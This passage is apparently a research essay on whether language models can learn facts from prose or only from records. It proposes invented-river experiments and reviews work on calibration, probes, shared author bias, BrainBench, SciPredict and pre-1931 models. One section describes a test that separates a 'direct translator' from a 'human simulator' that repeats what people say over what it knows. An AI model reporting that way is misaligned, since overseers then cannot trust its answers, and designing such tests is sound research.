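The probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked about the river is not a reliable substitute for an answer in words, because a token's probability depends on the kind of text the model is predicting. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to separate three quantities that people often confuse: how often text mentions heads, the best single guess about the next flip, and the actual chance of heads.

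The same distinction applies to ice on the river next March, when the chance of ice is 30%. When predicting the text of a travel guide, a model should give a sentence reporting ice a probability of about 1%, because guide writers rarely write one. In a quiz that scores only correct answers, it should never answer "ice", because "no ice" is the better guess every year. Always answering "no ice" is right 70% of the time, while answering "ice" at random in 30% of cases is right only 58% of the time.

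Writers mention unusual things more than ordinary ones. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. A model also splits the probability of a single answer among its different wordings, so "ice", "frozen" and "it froze over" each get only part of the total. Later stages of training, which reward good answers, distort the probabilities further by pushing them toward one preferred answer.

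According to Wagner and Abend, token probabilities match event probabilities only when the training text consists of faithful reports that appear as often as the events occur. An unselected gauge log meets this condition, though most prose does not, so researchers can start a new line of the log and read the model's estimate from the probability of "ice". For prose, Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability. The stated figure can also be wrong, as it was when the models all preferred 80% for the coin, but it does answer the question asked.

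### A test protocol

To test the river question fairly, researchers need records whose hidden facts they know but no author in the corpus does. They can create such records by inventing rivers.

1. Write logs for 600 rivers with random code names, 30 lines each. Give half of the rivers a 5% chance of ice each March and the other half a 60% chance. An ideal reader would then mistake one kind for the other less than once in 1,000 logs.
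2. Write travel pages for 400 of the rivers. For 200 they should agree with the log, and for the other 200 they should contradict it. Vary the number of pages per river from 1 to 1,000.
3. Mix everything into ordinary text and continue a model's pretraining on it. Train a second copy with the logs reassigned to the wrong rivers.
4. For each river, start a new log line and note the probability of "ice". Then ask in prose for the chance of ice in March, and ask something indirect, such as whether a boat company could safely take bookings for that month.
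5. Train a linear probe on the activations during the prose question, using half of the rivers in each group, and test it on the rest.

The reassigned logs show how much of a good result could come from the pages alone. The probe needs a separate check, because it might respond to surface features of the words. *Position* (2024) makes this point about a probe that reads inflation from a model of central-bank text. That probe's readings for sentences about birds shouldn't differ much from its readings for random noise. Likewise, a probe for ice should give no strong reading when the question is about a river's fish.

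The most informative cases are the rivers whose pages contradict their logs.

| New log line | Prose answer | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the log | Follows the log | Follows the log | The model learned the rate and can state it |
| Follows the log | Follows the pages | Follows the log | The rate is available during the question, but the answer repeats what people say |
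| Follows the log | Follows the pages | Fails | The model probably uses the rate only when it predicts logs, as Burns feared |
| Fails | Follows the pages | Fails | The model never learned the rate from the log |

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, as the early Othello probes showed. When a probe succeeds, the result still needs to be checked, usually by editing the activations to see whether the model's prose answer changes. Yuchi and colleagues did not do this.

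The same rivers can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The researchers fine-tune the model to answer prose questions about the rivers whose pages agree with their logs, where both reporters would give the same answers. They then ask about the rivers whose pages are wrong. A direct translator would answer from the log, and a human simulator from the pages. Fine-tuning also removes the probe's unfair advantage, since the model now gets labeled examples too.

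A model that succeeds with invented rivers might still be unable to state something that nobody knows about a real one. To test this, the researchers could train a model on a gauging station's older readings and keep the later ones out of the corpus. They could then ask the model in prose for a pattern that no author had described, and check its answer against the later readings.

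## Testing whether asserted text can supply the same truths

If a model passed the invented-rivers test, it would have learned from records something that no author knew. This would not show that only records can teach such things, because ordinary prose might also do so in two ways. Authors who are each a little wrong may be right on average, and facts known to different authors may together imply something that none of them believes.

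### Independent and shared errors

An author who looks at a river and guesses its width is a noisy instrument, so author $i$'s guess follows the formula for a thermometer reading, $x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$. Here all the authors share the bias $b$, while $\varepsilon_i$ is the author's own error, with variance $\sigma^2$. If these individual errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ guesses is

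$$E\big[(\bar x-\theta)^2\big] = b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose the individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 meters. The table gives the typical error of the average, which is the square root of the formula's value.

| Authors | No shared error | Everyone also overestimates by 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 22.4 m |
| 25 | 4 m | 10.8 m |
| 400 | 1 m | 10.05 m |
| 10,000 | 0.2 m | 10.00 m |

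Adding authors shrinks the second term of the formula and leaves the first unchanged. If the authors all copy a guess from the same guidebook, the second term doesn't shrink either, because every copy has the same error.

With no shared error, about 16 of the 400 authors would land within a meter of the true width by luck, so a comparison between rivers is a better example of a truth no author holds. Suppose another river is 3 meters narrower and has 400 different authors, and nobody has seen both rivers. Comparing the two average estimates gives the right order about 98% of the time. This works even if everyone overestimates by 10 meters, because the shared error cancels out. It fails if something misleads the authors about one river more than the other.

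Next-token training rewards a network for matching the average of the authors' width estimates. If a network centers its predictions 10 meters away from that average, its loss increases by about 0.18 bits per page, or 72 bits over 400 pages. If every author overestimates the width by 10 meters and a network centers its predictions on the true width, its loss increases by the same amount.

The journal articles on older antidepressants are an example of shared error, since they exaggerated the average effect by 0.10. If 50 published trials scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scatter adds 0.0008 to the expected squared error of the average and the bias adds 0.01, so reading more journal articles would barely help. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) treats this kind of bias as a flaw in the evidence that AI research assistants share and cites work showing that the proportion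 of positive results has risen across disciplines.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test, not yet carried out, of whether models inherit journals' bias toward positive results. For each medical field, researchers would compare the share of positive results in journals with the actual success rate in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors in fields where the gap is larger.

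### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Suppose one author writes that a ferry stops running only when the river has ice, and another writes that the ferry did not run on 4 March 1996. Together, these statements entail that the river had ice that day, though possibly neither author believed it. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and people have considered very few of those pairs.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a real example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply. Some papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped too easily. Others reported that fish oil reduces both the thickness and the clumping. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small double-blind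 trial in 1989, fish oil delayed the reaction to cold in patients with the primary form, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

Swanson's premises made his conclusion plausible but did not entail it, so the trial was still necessary. The premises came from laboratory measurements. A corpus without any tables of blood measurements could still contain the sentence "fish oil makes blood less thick", because scientists had already formed that belief from the measurements. The discovery therefore depended on instruments, even if a model never reads their output.

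Log loss doesn't directly reward a network for drawing a conclusion that no training page states or depends on. The network would have to draw it when asked, or combine the premises during training, as the models in *Connecting the Dots* combined distances.

Prose can supply truths in two other ways. Writers who try to hide what they know may still reveal it, as when a company suddenly stops mentioning a product's safety record, although in that case someone already knows the truth. Later corrections can also teach a network which kinds of claim tend to be wrong, so that it rates a new claim of that kind as less likely to be true before anyone has corrected it.

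### Small models trained on contradictory answers

Krestnikov's experiments with small networks come closest to a controlled test of the error formula. The random errors he tested resemble the variance term, and the single false rule resembles the shared bias.

The usual measure, which compares the right answer with a single wrong one, would have made the correct answer's 59.0% share against random errors look much stronger. On that measure, Krestnikov's largest original network, with 86 million parameters, gave the right answer the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. But each problem had about 12 possible wrong answers. A network that splits half its probability evenly among them gives each about 4%, so the right answer, at 50%, wins every comparison even though the network doesn't favor the truth overall. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of all the possible wrong answers,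 and withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper. On the new measure, his three smaller networks showed no preference for the truth, though he thinks it underrates very small networks.

Larger networks, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, were tested on problems that appeared nowhere in their training text, so the correct answers were truths no author held, in the limited sense that applies to computable facts. After training with random errors, the networks assigned the correct answer a probability of 54% to 57%. Matching the frequencies in the training text would give 50% or slightly more.

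Errors that a network can predict have a different effect from random ones. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus contained. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. Krestnikov can't tell whether the network moved toward the falsehood or just became less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct answer was still about twice as probable as the particular wrong one in the corpus. But the result fits the formula, since an error that a network can predict from the context isn't noise.

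He also varied the number of random errors per problem at 86 million parameters.

| Wrong answers for each right one | Share if the network matched frequencies | Actual share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The right answer kept its advantage even when wrong answers heavily outnumbered it, provided that the wrong answers disagreed with each other. When the networks wrote out their single most probable answer to new problems, the largest got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed the consistent rule. Part of that gap can arise without any preference for truth, because the right answer can be the most probable one when many wrong answers split the remaining probability. Similarly, in *Transcendence*, a network outplayed its chess teachers by choosing the most popular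 move.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose. He took Wikipedia paragraphs and changed names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs, the networks preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is about chance.

These experiments are only weak evidence that errors in asserted text cancel out. Half of the mathematical corpus consisted of correct derivations, which are closer to recorded text than to opinion. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on facts that people have to observe.

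### Results that nobody had published

No author in a model's training corpus could have read a finding that appeared after training ended, but one of them may have predicted it. A correct forecast could therefore come from recorded results, a theory that somebody already believed, or a leak of the answer.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test made from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each abstract, for instance by turning "decreases" into "increases", and left the background and methods alone. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test picked the real abstract over the altered one 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% counting only those who rated themselves most expert on the item. The language models, scored by which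 version they assigned the higher probability, averaged 81.4%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

The team checked in three ways whether BrainBench items had leaked into the models' training data. First, it compared each passage's probability under the model with how much ordinary file compression shrinks it. This method easily detects memorized text such as the Gettysburg Address, and it found no sign that the models had memorized BrainBench. But it also found no sign of memorization in scientific articles that certain models had definitely trained on, so it might miss text seen only once. Second, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Third, and most convincingly, the team trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, excluding preprints and the test items, and that model still beat the human experts.

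The source of the skill is harder to identify. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods. But scientists write an abstract's background after they know the result, and they choose which theory to mention. A model could pick the right answer because it had learned how neurons behave, recognized which theory the authors favored, or learned which findings journals tend to publish. BrainBench does not distinguish between these explanations. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This is weak evidence against the idea that models follow an argument from theory to result, since these models learned to predict in the opposite direction.

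The same items tended to be difficult for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models, compared with only 0.15 between models and people. By the error formula, pooling the forecasts of many models would therefore cancel little of their error, but pooling them with people's forecasts might cancel more.

Models did worse on a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after 31 March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others ask for a number or a written description of the result. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The developers of those two models have since replaced them.

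When Sehwag and colleagues gave models background chosen by experts, mostly from earlier studies cited in the same paper, accuracy rose by about 3 points. Background that the models wrote themselves often lowered accuracy. The expert background mixed findings with theory, so the gain can't be credited to either one alone. The main safeguard against answers leaking into the training data was to test on papers published after the models' cutoff dates. Developers' stated cutoff dates can differ from the real ones, so some answers may have leaked, but a leak would have raised the scores, and they were low anyway.

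The experts' confidence also predicted their accuracy, which rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. On BrainBench the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but there it was calculated from the probabilities of the two texts instead of being stated in words. A model may therefore contain a usable forecast that its written answer leaves out, as with the numbers that models encode but misstate.

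Social-science forecasts are different because a model may be able to learn to make them from asserted text alone, without instrument readings. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. These experiments mostly measured what people say in response to a message, and web pages also record what people say. Such text is evidence about the people who wrote it, even when it is a poor source on rivers. A network that learns from it how opinions vary with age, region and wording may learn facts about people that none of them knows.

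Researchers can also measure leakage instead of trying to rule it out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) used a model to forecast companies' capital spending and estimated how likely the model was to have memorized each outcome. In the period the training data covered, the forecasts were more strongly predictive where memorization was likely. After the training cutoff, that difference disappeared, but the forecasts still had some predictive power. The same method could show how much of a model's apparent success at predicting scientific results came from memory.

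### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers can test a model trained only on old text by asking it for later discoveries that we already know to be true. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose asking such models for later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. They have not yet reported results from this test.

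Researchers tested whether vintage models could write Python, a language that appeared 60 years after the models' training cutoff. Given 100 attempts and a few example functions in the prompt, the models solved a small share of the problems, and that share grew slowly with the amount of training. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one, the model talkie reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. People understood inverse operations long before 1931, so the model was applying an old idea in a new notation.

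Leakage of modern text into the training data is the main obstacle. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they report that an earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in through introductions added to old books or through misdated documents in archives.

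Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, catalog numbers, web addresses and editors' notes from a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. To check the result, they measured the probability that their model, TypewriterLM, assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, whereas a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to events from every period. This is good evidence that most of the text is old, but an average over thousands of events could hide one leaked paragraph, which might be enough to reveal a discovery.

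TypewriterLM's corpus would be a fairly good test of asserted text because it appears to contain few measurements. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of the tokens, and scientific papers from its Royal Society collection supply 0.13%. But many of the books are scientific and must contain tables, which scanning software often garbles. Before crediting a discovery to prose alone, researchers would have to sample the corpus to estimate how much of it is recorded data, as they would for a modern corpus.

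Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious version of the test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind and names a recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's project with models trained on text from before 1900. Hla's model card for one of them, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that his standard base model was trained on some later data, so he trained a separate, cleaner one. His pipeline also ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, so it would be hard to credit a success to next-token prediction.

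Even if a model clearly succeeded with the 1911 cutoff, the source of its skill would be unclear. Einstein had published special relativity by then and had argued that gravity bends light, so the corpus would contain several of his premises. It would also contain astronomers' finding that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. A researcher could separate the effect of the premises from that of the observations by training a second model on the same text without the observations of Mercury.

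### Column names and numbers

Much of what people learn from data depends on knowing what the columns mean, so sharply dividing records from assertions may hide how they work together. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave five language models tables from 20 scientific datasets, with and without the column names. Each prompt included up to 100 example rows, and the models had to predict one value in a new row. A name like "air temperature" is asserted text, and it lets the model use whatever it learned about air temperature in pretraining.

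In the median R² values below, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| What the models received | Score or change |
|---|---|
| Correct names, no example rows | −0.335 |
| Correct names, five example rows | 0.346 |
| Gain from correct names with five rows | +0.343 |
| Gain from names attached to the wrong columns | +0.046 |
| Gain from names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |
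| Gain from correct names with 100 rows | +0.04 |

Using general knowledge without any rows, the models did worse than guessing the average. Given five rows without names, they did about as well as conventional statistical programs, which also did no better than the average. With both general knowledge and five rows, they predicted about a third of the variation. By 100 rows, the names were almost redundant. The pattern also held on the six datasets that appeared after all five models' training cutoffs, so memorized tables don't explain it.

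Ma and colleagues then tested how models combine input names with example rows, using tasks based on physical formulas. At first, the two inputs had equal values in every row, so the rows could not distinguish their effects. The models relied on the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship. As the researchers added rows that contradicted the names, the predictions moved gradually toward the relationship in those rows. Four of the five models combined the two sources roughly according to Bayes' rule, with the names as the starting belief and the rows as evidence.

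All of this happened in the prompt, so it shows what a trained model can do with a record, not what a network learns from one in pretraining. The knowledge behind the names may also have come partly from tables. But if pretraining works similarly, a short gauge log could teach a network more when the surrounding prose explains how ice, temperature and flow are related. A thousand wrong travel pages would probably also give the network a strong starting belief, which 30 lines of log might shift only partway.

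### An experiment that would decide it

None of these tests compares the same corpus with and without records while controlling whether authors share an error. Researchers could run such a test with an invented world, which avoids leakage because no real text describes that world. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws, to test whether AI systems can discover simple theories.

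The invented law relates the rock under a river to how often the river freezes in March. The researchers make up 40 kinds of rock, in 20 pairs. In each pair, rivers over one rock freeze in 30% of Marches and rivers over the other in 40%. Each rock has 20 rivers, and each river has ten short pages, each by a different simulated author who mentions the rock in passing and estimates how often the river freezes. No author knows more than one river, so no author can believe that one rock's rivers freeze more often than the other's.

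The corpus comes in four versions.

1. In half of the versions, each author's estimate is off by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the other half, authors make the same random errors, but everyone who writes about the rarely freezing rock also guesses 20 points too high, perhaps because that rock is pale and looks like ice from a distance.
2. Within each half, one version includes a 30-line gauge log for every river, with the name of the rock in its heading. The other has logs of the same length and format, but with the readings shuffled among all the rivers, so that they contain no information about the rocks.

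The researchers continue a model's pretraining on each version, mixed with ordinary text, and then ask in prose which rock's rivers freeze more often. They should also ask indirectly, for example where a skating club should look for a site. Each model gets 20 such comparisons, and a model that guesses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. An ideal reader would get almost every comparison right from the pages with independent errors, and would get fewer than one in 5,000 wrong from the logs.

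| Corpus | Prediction if prose can supply the truth | Prediction if only records can |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, shuffled logs | Right | No better than guessing |
| Shared error, shuffled logs | Confidently wrong | No better than guessing |
| Independent errors, real logs | Right | Right, if the model can state what it learned |
| Shared error, real logs | Depends on which source weighs more | Right, if the model can state what it learned |

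The first row directly tests the word "only", because a model that answers correctly there has learned a comparison that no author believed from people's estimates alone. The last row tests whether records can correct a mistake that every author makes. The researchers could vary the number of pages per river from ten to a thousand to find where the model starts to follow the prose over the records. If the model failed in all four versions, they would learn little about either kind of text, because the model might be unable to combine anything across documents. To test pooled premises, they could add pairs of pages like the ferry example, with the two facts always on different pages and the conclusion on none.

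The invented authors are simpler than real ones, who copy, argue, change their minds and read each other's data. A version with real text would train two models on text from before a cutoff date, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus without its tables and measurements, and test both on findings made after that date. But the second corpus would still contain conclusions scientists had drawn from the deleted measurements, such as that fish oil makes blood less thick. The second model's successes would therefore show only that a model can do without the records once people have interpreted them.
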